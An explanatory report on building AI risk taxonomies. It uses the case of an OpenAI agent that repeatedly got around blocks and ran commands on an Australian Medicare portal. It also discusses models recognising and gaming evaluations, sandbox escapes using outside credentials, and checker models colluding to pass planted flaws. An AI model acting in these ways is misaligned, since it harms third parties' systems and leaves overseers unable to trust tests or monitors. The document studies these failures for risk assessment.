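| Model, at its highest tested setting | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, maths and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

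Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers. Even for one model and one subject, the error rate depends on the settings. When Gemini 4 Carbon was set to reason less before answering, its score for maths and symbols fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its vision score barely moved. A customer who chooses the cheaper setting could therefore change the error rate substantially.

How hard people find a question is a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong. People who tried the original pool of questions did best on pictures (84%) and worst on maths and symbols (76%). The models did the reverse, scoring highest on maths and symbols (98%) and lowest on pictures (83%). A team that lists hazards by asking which tasks people find hard will therefore look in the wrong places, because it will check the model's arithmetic but trust it to count the boxes in a photograph.

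Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, while the other three caused hardly any errors. A company that has a second model check the first may therefore gain as little as ETS did from its second reviewer.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The scores also don't show that people are more reliable. Individuals working with pen and paper correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final families, a lower share than the best models, and the researchers did not ask them to answer 16 times.

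Narrow systems such as the X-ray software also perform unevenly, but an assessor can test each main subgroup, and an ordinary image classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. For a general model, nobody has a complete list of subgroups, and the model may answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. A taxonomy entry such as "wrong answers" is too broad to test until the assessor specifies the task, the type of input, the model's settings and how many times in a row the answer has to be right.

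### Models that recognise tests

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has the chance to do otherwise. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

This matters if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2% of situations it takes for real and never in situations it suspects are tests. A tester runs 1,000 scenarios, and the model suspects 960 of them. Only the other 40 can reveal the problem, so the tester should expect 0.8 violations and has about a 45% chance of seeing none. The measured rate would be about 0.08%, one twenty-fifth of the true 2%. Running more scenarios of the same kind would reduce the random error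 in the estimate but would not bring it closer to 2% on average.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they were aware that they were being tested. The study used earlier models, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

The 96% figure is the share of tests in which the model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than believing it. Without the rate in ordinary use, the figure does not show how well the model can tell tests from real work. If the model had the same thought in 96% of its ordinary jobs, it would have no way to save its good behaviour for tests. It would behave as if someone might always be checking, which is what most developers would like.

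In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) examined whether older models could distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 conversations and records of agents' work, some from each source, and asked models to identify the tests. Given one of each, the best model rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Rating everything as a likely test would not raise this score, so models could tell the difference fairly well by early 2025.

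A narrow product can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and turned on full pollution controls only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that behaviour into the software, and an inspector who read the code could have found it. A general model can recognise a test without being programmed to, because its training data includes a great deal about AI evaluations, and a scenario with an invented company and an easy opportunity to misbehave resembles them.

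A model's recognition that it is being tested weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have broken into the simulated network without hacking skill, so its success is sound evidence of that skill whether or not it suspected a test. A failure is less informative, because a model might deliberately underperform. Good behaviour is the weakest evidence, because a safe model and one that is only acting safe will both behave well.

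A tester can make a scenario harder to recognise as a test by copying real tasks, including their typing errors, irrelevant files and half-finished conversations. This is most difficult for the most serious hazards. For example, to test whether an agent would misuse a company's bank account, the tester can either give it a real account and risk losing money, or build an imitation and risk the agent noticing.

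## Choosing how to sort the entries

An assessor places a hazard, such as a model's skill at hacking, in a taxonomy according to the taxonomy's *axes*, the questions used to sort its entries. If a child pulls a pan of hot oil off the stove, the accident could go under "unattended cooking", "children" or "burns", depending on whether the axis is the cause, the victim or the injury. A fire-safety trainer would want to look it up by cause, while a hospital planning its burns unit would want to find it by injury.

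The choice can also decide who deals with an event. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says it used to treat misalignment largely as a research question and report it in research publications. When misaligned agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company followed its procedure for security incidents instead. Both labels fit, since misalignment caused the security breach. But a research team may publish its findings months later, whereas a security team is supposed to contact the victim.

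### What happened to the Medicare portal

One incident documented in some detail is enough to compare the main schemes. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI's research team used an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) records that the agent was repeatedly blocked and found a way around the blocks. It got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

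The timeline also quotes OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, deleted data or set up lasting access.

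OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. It did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and it sent that email to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the message a day and a half later.

Accounts of the damage differ. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor" and said the system had not been compromised. That second claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, because an outsider who can run instructions on a server and write files to it has compromised it in the ordinary sense. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information,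 but the prime minister said the information was non-sensitive. On the evidence so far, the agent broke into a government server but harmed no identifiable person, and OpenAI was slow to report the breach.

### How the main schemes came about

The MIT AI Risk Repository began as an attempt to merge existing taxonomies. For *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched academic databases, followed up references and asked authors whose documents they had found to suggest more. They recorded each risk with its quotation and page number, at first from 43 documents and later from 65, for a total of 1,612 risks.

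The team made two classifications because the risks would not fit into one. Some documents listed broad causes, such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others listed specific hazards, such as "Noisy Training Data", and there was no sensible way to map one kind of category onto the other.

The causal one has three axes: entity (whether a human or an AI caused the risk), intent (whether the outcome was intentional) and timing (whether the risk arises before or after deployment). Each axis also has an "other" value. The domain classification sorts the same risks into 24 subdomains under seven headings:

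1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

To build each classification, the team picked the existing scheme that fitted best, sorted the risks with it, and changed it wherever a risk had no place. For the domains, they started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. Its six areas correspond closely to the first six domains. The team added the seventh, which now holds 26% of the risks, more than any other domain. This is a good reason to test a borrowed scheme on many examples before adopting it.

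The causal classification started from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2016), which sorts the ways an AI could become dangerous into eight pathways, by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause. The four causes are a person's deliberate act, a mistake, the environment, and the AI's own development, for instance if it improves itself in an unwanted direction.

Turchin and Denkenberger also sort their entries, all of them global catastrophes, in a grid. One axis is how advanced the AI is, from narrow software to mature superintelligence, and the other is whose agency, if anyone's, causes the catastrophe.

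AIR 2024, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, is based on policies instead of research papers. It covers what is restricted or treated as a risk in eight government policies, from the European Union, the United States and China, and in 16 company policies. It sorts these risks into a four-level tree, with 4 categories at the top level, then 16, then 45, and 314 at the lowest. It therefore leaves out any risk that no government or company had yet written about in 2024.

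AgentDoG (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses a model to check the record of an agent's actions. If the model finds something unsafe, it labels it by the source of the risk, how the agent failed, and the real-world harm. For example, the source might be a web page with hidden instructions, the failure an unauthorised payment, and the harm the lost money.

### The same breach under each scheme

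The placements in this table follow from the schemes' definitions, though another coder could dispute several of them.

| Scheme | Where the Medicare breach goes | Facts with no place |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, causal | Caused by an AI, before deployment, intent unclear | The break-in itself and its victim |
| MIT, domain | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | The damage to somebody else's server |
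| AIR 2024 | Security risks, as a network intrusion | That nobody had asked for an intrusion |
| AgentDoG | A fault in the agent, an action beyond its permission, harm to a system's security | The missing safeguards and the late notice |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | AI short of superintelligence, acting on its own agency | The small scale of the harm |
| Yampolskiy | Before deployment, by mistake | What the agent did and to whom |

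Intent is the hardest axis to code. In the MIT scheme, a risk is intentional if it comes from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". The agent got into the portal as a step towards its goal, so the breach looks intentional. But OpenAI's researchers expected a report on medicine spending, so it also looks unintentional. The definition doesn't specify whose goal counts. This rarely matters for a narrow system such as an X-ray reader, which has no plan of its own, but an agent's goal can differ from its user's.

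The ambiguity affected the Australian government's response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious cyber activity but were not designed for an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they were late to consider its implications beyond the server. A taxonomy can avoid this problem by using separate axes for what the people wanted and what the system was trying to do. The record of the agent's steps is usually the best evidence for the second axis.

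Sorting risks by whether they arise before or after deployment can also cause problems. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the unauthorised access "during internal training and evaluation", which would normally count as before deployment. Yet the agent was already acting on other people's computers, and the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer. Someone searching a taxonomy for harms to outsiders might reasonably look only at risks after deployment and would miss this one. In the MIT database, 62% of the risks arise after deployment and only 13% before it. For agents, the moment the system can first affect anything outside the developer's own computers is a better dividing line than release to customers.

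The MIT domains include a subdomain for cyberattacks, but it belongs to "Malicious actors and misuse", and this case had no malicious actor. Another subdomain covers security vulnerabilities in AI systems, whereas the vulnerability in this case was in a government server. That leaves the subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals. It matches the cause, but it would also include an agent that flatters its user to get a better rating, so a security officer looking for break-ins would have to read every entry in it.

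AIR 2024 covers break-ins, but its categories suit tests in which a user asks for something forbidden and the model should refuse. The request to research medicine spending was harmless, so the model could refuse every request to hack in a test built from AIR 2024, and the test could still miss that the model would hack to finish an ordinary job.

Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme, applied strictly, excludes the breach because nothing close to a global catastrophe occurred. The breach fits only by analogy, as a small example of an AI getting around restrictions. Yampolskiy's grid can classify it, but the label "by mistake" is debatable. That label is based on OpenAI's decision to run a model without the usual safeguards and with internet access. A coder who gave more weight to the agent's own choice of route might instead name the AI's own development as the cause.

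A taxonomy should also include near misses. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI did not think the episode at the Institute of Health and Welfare met its criterion for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". A harm axis without a value for "none known" would exclude that episode, even though the same agent was looking for non-public data there shortly before succeeding elsewhere.

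### Causes and harms in one list

The most common fault in risk taxonomies is to put causes, events and harms in a single list, as if they were alternatives. The MIT domain classification, for example, lists "Governance failure", which is a cause, alongside "Cyberattacks", which are events, and "Environmental harm", which is a harm. The overlap is explicit in the subdomain on dangerous capabilities, which include hacking. Slattery and colleagues define these as capabilities that may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or system failure, each of which is also listed separately.

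Double counting follows easily. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 2% chance each year that someone will use a chatbot to break into its network and steal patient records, at a cost of $10 million. The expected loss is

2% × $10 million = $200,000 a year

Now suppose the hospital's risk register has separate entries for "dangerous AI capabilities", "cyberattacks" and "loss of privacy", and a different manager fills in each one. All three think of the same theft and write down $200,000, so the register shows $600,000. A security service that would prevent the theft for $300,000 a year now seems to save the hospital $300,000, when it would really lose $100,000. (The figures are invented.)

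The MIT team seems to have avoided double counting in its own totals by giving each risk one domain, since the seven domains' shares add up to 99% after rounding. With this method, anyone who counts the entries under "Cyberattacks" will miss cyberattack risks filed under dangerous capabilities. That is tolerable in a reference database, where readers can also search by keyword, but not in a register that people use to set budgets. Citing subdomains by name as well as number avoids confusion, because the paper numbers cyberattacks 4.2 and fraud 4.3, while the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses them.

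Victims can also be counted twice. For the Medicare breach, the AI Incident Database lists six harmed parties: the portal, Services Australia, the Australian government, "government agencies", "targets of autonomous AI-enabled intrusion operations" and "information security". The portal belongs to Services Australia, which is part of the government, and the next two labels are general classes that include the government. Information security is not a party. The labels help people find the entry in different ways, but a researcher who added them up would count six victims for a breach of one server.

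A quick way to find most of these faults is to ask, for any two values on the same axis, whether one could lead to the other in a single event. Misalignment can lead to a security breach, which can lead to a loss of privacy, so these values belong on separate axes. Fraud and a car crash are different outcomes that seldom cause each other, so they can share an axis. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models also separates the sources of risk from the risks themselves.

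The check can't settle every case, because the same event can be both a harm and a cause of further harm. If a model leaks someone's password, that person has already lost privacy, and a thief can then use the password to empty their bank account. The taxonomy's builder has to decide where a harm begins and write the decision down.

### A list or a grid

Once causes and harms are on separate axes, the taxonomy becomes a grid. Suppose it has 8 sources of risk, 10 ways to fail and 9 kinds of harm:

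8 × 10 × 9 = 720 cells

The builder has to define only 27 values (8 + 10 + 9) to get those 720 combinations. A flat list with the same detail would need a separate entry for every combination that could occur. Adding a tenth kind of harm would take one new definition in the grid but up to 80 new entries in the list, one for each pairing of a source and a way to fail.

Most of the cells will be empty. With 200 incidents, the size of Hoffmann's random sample, at least 520 cells would be empty even if no two incidents shared a cell. In practice, the number would be higher because incidents cluster. An empty cell doesn't necessarily mean a low risk, because the combination may be impossible, may not have happened yet, or may have gone unreported, and the grid alone doesn't show which.

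Empty cells can still be useful as prompts. Turchin and Denkenberger report that their classification helped them identify several new risks. But a team that discussed each of the 720 cells for ten minutes would need 120 hours. It would do better to start with only the 72 pairs of sources and harms, which would take 12 hours, and then consider the ways to fail for the pairs that seem plausible.

Statistics work better when they use one axis at a time. Two hundred incidents spread over 8 sources average 25 per source, which is enough for rough comparisons, while the average over the full grid is about 0.3 per cell. Coders also agree less often when they have to match on more axes. If two people agree 90% of the time on each of three axes, and their disagreements are independent, they will put an incident in the same cell about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

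An axis can also be sound in principle but too hard to apply. In the MIT database, the coders marked 31% of the risks "other" for intent, because they coded each risk as its source presented it and the source had not made the intent clear. A builder who can't place that many entries on an axis should redefine the axis or drop it.

A tree such as AIR 2024 is easier to browse than a grid, since a reader can go from 4 branches to 314 categories in three steps. Parts of it are small grids written out as lists. Its privacy branch, for example, pairs kinds of action, such as unauthorised collection, with kinds of data, such as health records. This pairing works well for tests because each pair can become a set of prompts.

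### Matching the scheme to the job

The MIT domains are probably the best choice for a first brainstorm about a new product. Their overlaps matter little at that stage, and their breadth helps people think of risks outside their own field. AIR 2024 is better for testing which requests a chatbot refuses, and the benchmark built from it has several thousand prompts. AgentDoG's three labels are much more informative than either taxonomy for finding out why an agent went wrong.

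Yampolskiy's grid and the MIT causal axes help a company decide when to put controls in place and whom to guard against. If a hazard arises before deployment, a filter on the public product won't stop it. Turchin and Denkenberger's grid would be of little use to a hospital, but it suits people who plan for catastrophes over decades and want to know which dangers come with which stage of AI.

Some ways of sorting, such as the failure table for the X-ray software, work only for narrow systems because they depend on the system having a single intended use. "Misses disease" and "flags a healthy patient" are failures only because the software's job is to find disease. Sorting by sector has a similar limit, since the same chatbot may give medical advice in one conversation and legal advice in the next. Hoffmann's mechanisms cover both kinds of system, but the boundary between misuse and ordinary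 use depends on what the developer intended. When someone uses a general chatbot as a therapist, the developer may have neither planned for that use nor forbidden it, so someone coding the entry has little basis for choosing a label.

AgentDoG partly avoids this problem. A general-purpose agent has no fixed task, but each run usually has one, along with some limits on what the agent may do. The Medicare agent's task was to research medicine spending, and the blocks it met showed the limits. An assessor can compare the agent's actions with the task and limits, much as the X-ray assessor compares the software's flags with the patients' diagnoses. This requires a good log, and it works less well for a long conversation in which the user never sets a task.

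Separate axes for source, failure and harm are therefore the best starting point for most people building a taxonomy for general-purpose systems. These axes still leave out the developer's conduct, which the Medicare case suggests recording as plain facts beside the labels. In that case, internet access was on, the usual safeguards were off, and 83 days passed before anyone told the victim.

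## Listing what the software can do, tends to do and is allowed to do

The Medicare portal breach probably required a *capability*, a *propensity* and an *affordance*. A capability is something a model can do when someone sets it to the task, and this agent could run its own instructions on somebody else's server. A propensity is something a model tends to do when several behaviours are open to it, and the agent kept looking for a way in after something blocked it. An affordance is something the setting lets a model do through its tools, permissions, users or oversight, and OpenAI had connected the agent to the internet without the usual safeguards. All three belong on the source axis of a taxonomy for general-purpose systems.

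A taxonomy for narrow systems can usually combine what the software can do, tends to do and is allowed to do, because the design largely fixes all three. For example, X-ray triage software can recognise signs of disease, flags a scan when its score passes a threshold, and moves that scan up the queue. Its maker decided all of this before the hospital bought it. The hospital can still change what the software is allowed to do, for instance by sending unflagged patients home without a radiologist reading their scans, but an assessor can list the few possible changes.

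Different people determine a general-purpose model's capabilities, propensities and affordances at different times. The developer's main training run determines most of the capabilities. Propensities depend heavily on later training, on the instructions a customer writes and on any fine-tuning. Affordances depend on whoever builds the product, and often on users, who may give an assistant access to their files. A single entry for "hacking" covering all three would go out of date whenever one of these people changed something, and a reader could not tell what had changed.

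### One model, two products

Anthropic sells "the same underlying model" under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards in the first such pair. When a question to Fable 5 touched on certain topics, a weaker model answered it instead. This happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

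Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This finding applies to both products, so a taxonomy that recorded only capabilities would rate them the same, even though what the public can get from Fable depends on its safeguards.

Whether a safeguard counts as a propensity or an affordance depends on how it works. If the developer trains a model to refuse, the refusal is a propensity, and any copy of the weights keeps it until someone trains it away. A separate filter on the company's servers is an affordance. Users can't remove it by fine-tuning, but a stolen copy of the weights won't include it. An assessor can't tell from a refusal alone which kind of safeguard produced it, so they have to ask the developer.

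Propensity and capability can also move in opposite directions. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was better than Mythos 5 at finding software flaws and less inclined to leave its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it during tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

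The later model was also more capable in other ways. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on one machine-learning task and information from Anthropic. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had matched or beaten Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. In this case, the more capable model did not break out more often.

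The drop may overstate the improvement if Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested as often as it did in the British government's tests. The rates also don't apply to ordinary work, because Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox.

Even a real improvement in propensity can disappear if the affordances grow. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the two rates did hold in ordinary work, and that a company gives Mythos 5 1,000 jobs a month in which it could reach somebody else's password:

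1,000 × 39% = 390 unauthorised uses

With Mythos 5.2 the figure would fall to 31. But if the company is so pleased with the new model that it raises the number of such jobs to 13,000, the figure becomes

13,000 × 3.1% = 403 unauthorised uses

The company would have a much better-behaved model and slightly more incidents than before.

### The capabilities in the European code

The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models has the most useful ready-made list of risk sources. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, and companies can follow it voluntarily to meet their duties under the AI Act. Appendix 1.3 of its *Safety & Security Chapter* lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 "affordances and other systemic risk sources". The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but many of the entries also apply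 to weaker general-purpose models.

Four of the capabilities could directly cause harm if someone used them: hacking, helping with weapons, manipulating people, and seriously infringing fundamental rights. Another five let a model carry out long tasks in the world, for instance by planning far ahead, using tools or controlling machines. One of these five, the ability to process several kinds of input, also gives attackers more ways in. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model usually resists attacks better through some kinds of input, such as text, images or sound, than through others, so an attacker can pick the weakest.

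The remaining five can mislead an assessor or make an assessment go out of date. *Learning new tasks* is the most easily overlooked. A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in the user's message, with no change to its weights. If a user pastes in the manual for an obscure factory controller, the model may gain a skill that nobody tested before release. Gipiškis and colleagues cite work in which examples in the prompt led a model to resume tasks that fine-tuning had taught it to avoid. The X-ray software, by contrast, learns nothing from the scans it reads unless its maker retrains it.

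*Reasoning about itself* covers what a model can work out about its own construction, its surroundings and whether it is being tested. Gipiškis and colleagues give a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room as a simple example. Much of this ability is useful, since an assistant should know that it can't open a certain type of file. But it also helps a model recognise tests, which is a reason to doubt the test results for every propensity, so the taxonomy should link this entry to all of them.

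The other capabilities in this group let a model evade oversight, copy or improve itself, and automate AI research. Copying matters because switching off the original does not stop the copy. A model that is good at AI research can help build its successor sooner, which leaves less time to assess the current one.

### The propensities, including those of groups

Three of the ten propensities are inventing facts, bias and unreliable performance, and the last two are also familiar from narrow systems. Another five concern conduct that people did not want. The code lists misalignment with human *intent* separately from misalignment with human *values*, which matters when the user's own aim is harmful. If a landlord asks for a letter to evict a tenant illegally, a model that writes it well follows the landlord's intent but disregards the tenant's rights.

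*Lawlessness*, an unusual entry in this group, means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties of a person in the same position, or for the legally protected interests of the people affected. This definition helps in assessing the Medicare breach, where it was hard to say whether the agent acted intentionally. An assessor can instead ask what the law would have required of a human researcher who ran into the same blocks.

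The last two propensities appear only when several models work together. Suppose a company has one copy of a model write software and another copy check it. The copies *collude* if the checker knowingly lets through a flaw that the writer planted. The checker can also let flaws through without any shared aim, because models tend to rate their own writing above text from other sources, as Gipiškis and colleagues note. Using a checker from another developer should reduce this favouritism, but the two models might still collude.

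Models can also fail to coordinate. For example, two purchasing agents at one company may bid against each other for the same spare part, so the company can overpay even if neither agent makes a mistake. An assessor who tests one model at a time will miss both collusion and poor coordination, however many questions the test contains.

Several subjects appear in more than one part of the code. The table shows why the separate entries are useful, using examples that do not come from the code.

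| Subject | Capability | Propensity | Affordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Can operate a computer | Opens files the task doesn't need | Has access to the payroll system |
| Deception | Can write a convincing lie | Hides its own mistakes | Messages customers without review |
| Independence | Can work for hours without help | Carries on after a block | Nobody checks the work until the end |

Each column also requires different evidence. An assessor needs tests that elicit the model's best performance to measure capabilities, and tests in which more than one behavior is possible to measure propensities. The assessor can check most affordances by reading the product's settings.

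### The affordances, and the balance of offence and defence

The third part of the code is the least tidy. Some of its 13 entries are settings that a company can change, such as access to tools, the level of human oversight and how the developer releases the model. Others are facts about exposure and vulnerability in the world, such as the number of users and how easily their surroundings could be harmed. It would help to split the entries into two lists, because a product manager can withdraw a tool within a day but can't decide how quickly hospitals install security updates.

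The *offence-defence balance* belongs on the second list. Skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so its effect depends on who uses it first and how well. The code includes in this balance the number, capacity and motivation of the people who might misuse a model.

Some illustrative figures show why defenders can be at a disadvantage. Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws in a hospital's software, any one of which would let an attacker in. The hospital uses the model first and has a 95% chance of fixing each flaw before an attacker finds it. If the fixes are independent, the chance that it closes all of them is

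0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

With only 10 flaws, the chance would be about 60%. So the same model can favour the attacker at a hospital with old, badly maintained software and the defender at one with better software. An assessor could not work out which case applies by testing the model alone.

How a developer releases a model can affect whether attackers or defenders benefit more from it. Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, which gave them time to look for flaws before attackers had a similar tool. A developer that publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, gives attackers and defenders access on the same day. A head start does little for defenders if they can't fix the flaws they find, and it ends once another developer publishes an equally capable model.

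### What another catalogue adds

Gipiškis and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI Standards Lab, arrange the risk sources in their catalogue mainly by stage of development and use, from data collection to effects on society. They released the catalogue into the public domain so that standards writers can copy its entries. They call it a checklist and warn that it is not exhaustive.

The catalogue's main advantage over the code is that it includes the causes of bad capabilities and propensities, such as people with no medical training labelling medical data, or an attacker slipping harmful examples into a fine-tuning set. It also covers failures of assessment. If the training data included the test questions, a model's score means little, and translated copies of the questions are especially hard to detect. Assessment may also be compromised when an auditor depends on the developer for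 future work. Other entries include competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, failures shared by many products built on one model, and energy use.

The code covers some of these matters elsewhere, for instance in its standards for testing, but Appendix 1.3 does not list them as sources of risk. It should, because a leaked test, though harmless by itself, can lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

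The catalogue is also more specific than the code in places. The code's entry for capabilities that could infringe fundamental rights names a harm but not the skills that could cause it, so the assessor has to work those out. Gipiškis and colleagues describe one such skill, which an assessor can test for. A language model may be able to infer a person's age, political leanings or country of birth from ordinary messages, and a company could then use the guess to treat that person unfairly.

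Because the catalogue lists controls beside risk sources, it can show where a control creates a new problem. For example, training a model too strictly to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse safe ones that look similar. Fine-tuning may give a customer's version of a model skills that the original developer did not anticipate. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, though this effect is milder than the broad misalignment that followed training on bad advice. One round of fine-tuning can therefore change both capability and propensity without changing any permissions.

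The code covers the offence-defence balance, the number of users, collusion between models and the automation of AI research, none of which is a separate risk source in the catalogue. Some of these matter more now that companies run many agents at once. A builder could make a first list by taking the three headings from the code and using the catalogue to fill in the causes under each.

### Do company frameworks neglect affordances?

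Ziosi and colleagues say that many leading AI companies' safety frameworks focus on capabilities and propensities and treat affordances less systematically. Such frameworks can obscure how a product's configuration, forms of access and links to other software affect the risk. The researchers class this as a failure to apply accepted methods, since standard risk management already requires companies to consider the setting. The company documents they cite date from 2025.

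A newer document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), only partly supports the criticism. It applies the company's safety policy to its models. Its case that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe has eight main claims. The first concerns capability (what the models could do covertly), and the next three concern propensity (misalignment). The case also covers affordances, since the fifth claim considers use inside Anthropic separately from use by customers, and an appendix describes how the company monitors and sandboxes models internally.

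What the model is allowed to do is less prominent in the parts of the report that cover thresholds for action and limitations. The two thresholds that the company had recently updated, on automated AI research and on new biological and chemical weapons, are both about capability. The section on limitations has four headings: stronger hidden capabilities, sudden changes as models grow, models that recognise tests, and misalignment that appears only in some contexts. None is about a customer connecting the model to something new. This is one report from one company, so it can't show whether the criticism is still true of most others.

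The code encourages the emphasis on capability. For each risk it specifies, a company must define tiers in terms of capabilities. The company may add propensities, estimates of risk and "other suitable metrics", but the code does not mention affordances at this point. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, has the same emphasis. It lists affordances among the things a company considers when selecting risks, but its tier for hacking depends only on capability. A model reaches the tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

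Fable and Mythos would fall into the same tier under that rule because they are one model. The template addresses the difference between them later, in its safeguards, which require identity checks on customers who want advanced hacking capabilities. It therefore treats affordances mainly as controls. A company that thinks of them only as controls will check that its own restrictions are in place, but it may never ask what access its customers have added.

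There is still a good case for setting thresholds by capability. A developer can measure a model's skills before release, when it doesn't yet know what customers will build. If the model can't plan a cyberattack even with good tools and a determined user, few settings will make it dangerous in that respect. And once a developer has published a model's weights, it controls hardly any of the affordances. These are reasons to test capabilities first, but not to leave affordances out of the taxonomy, particularly when a company runs the model on its own servers and can see which tools each customer connects.

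Under METR's template, the company runs a quick set of tests before it gives a model new tools or lets new teams use it, and repeats the full assessment when affordances change materially. Any builder could copy this rule. For example, giving an office assistant permission to send email doesn't change its weights or test scores, but someone should review its risk register before it sends the first message.

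## Listing the harms

A list of risk sources, such as skill at hacking, a habit of working around blocks and an open internet connection, doesn't show who might get hurt or how. Someone building a taxonomy can sort the harms by how they come about: deliberate misuse, malfunction, loss of control, interaction among many agents, or the combined effect of widespread use. Each entry still needs a label for the harm itself, such as injury or lost money.

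Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they count loss of control and failures among agents as malfunctions. A working list is more useful if it gives these two their own headings, because the controls differ. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but accuracy is little help if the model hides what it is doing, or if none of eight agents checks a result because each relies on another to do it.

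### Deliberate misuse

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

The misuse entry for a narrow system follows from its one ability. A voice-cloning program can impersonate people, so its maker can list whom criminals would want to impersonate and which checks a cloned voice might defeat, such as a bank's telephone identification. A general-purpose assistant can also help with the rest of the fraud, including finding out who approves payments and writing the email that sets up the call. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a phishing email that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an AI-written profile of its target. The email compliments the target on a paper about detecting phishing and includes a link.

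Cheap tailoring widens the range of victims. Suppose a con artist's time costs $20 for each person approached and one person in 100 falls for the story. The fraud pays only if the average victim loses more than

100 × $20 = $2,000

If a model can do a fraudster's work for 10 cents a person, taking $10 from a victim is enough to make the fraud worthwhile, so people with very little money become targets. (The figures are illustrative.) The fraudster also no longer needs to write well or speak the victim's language.

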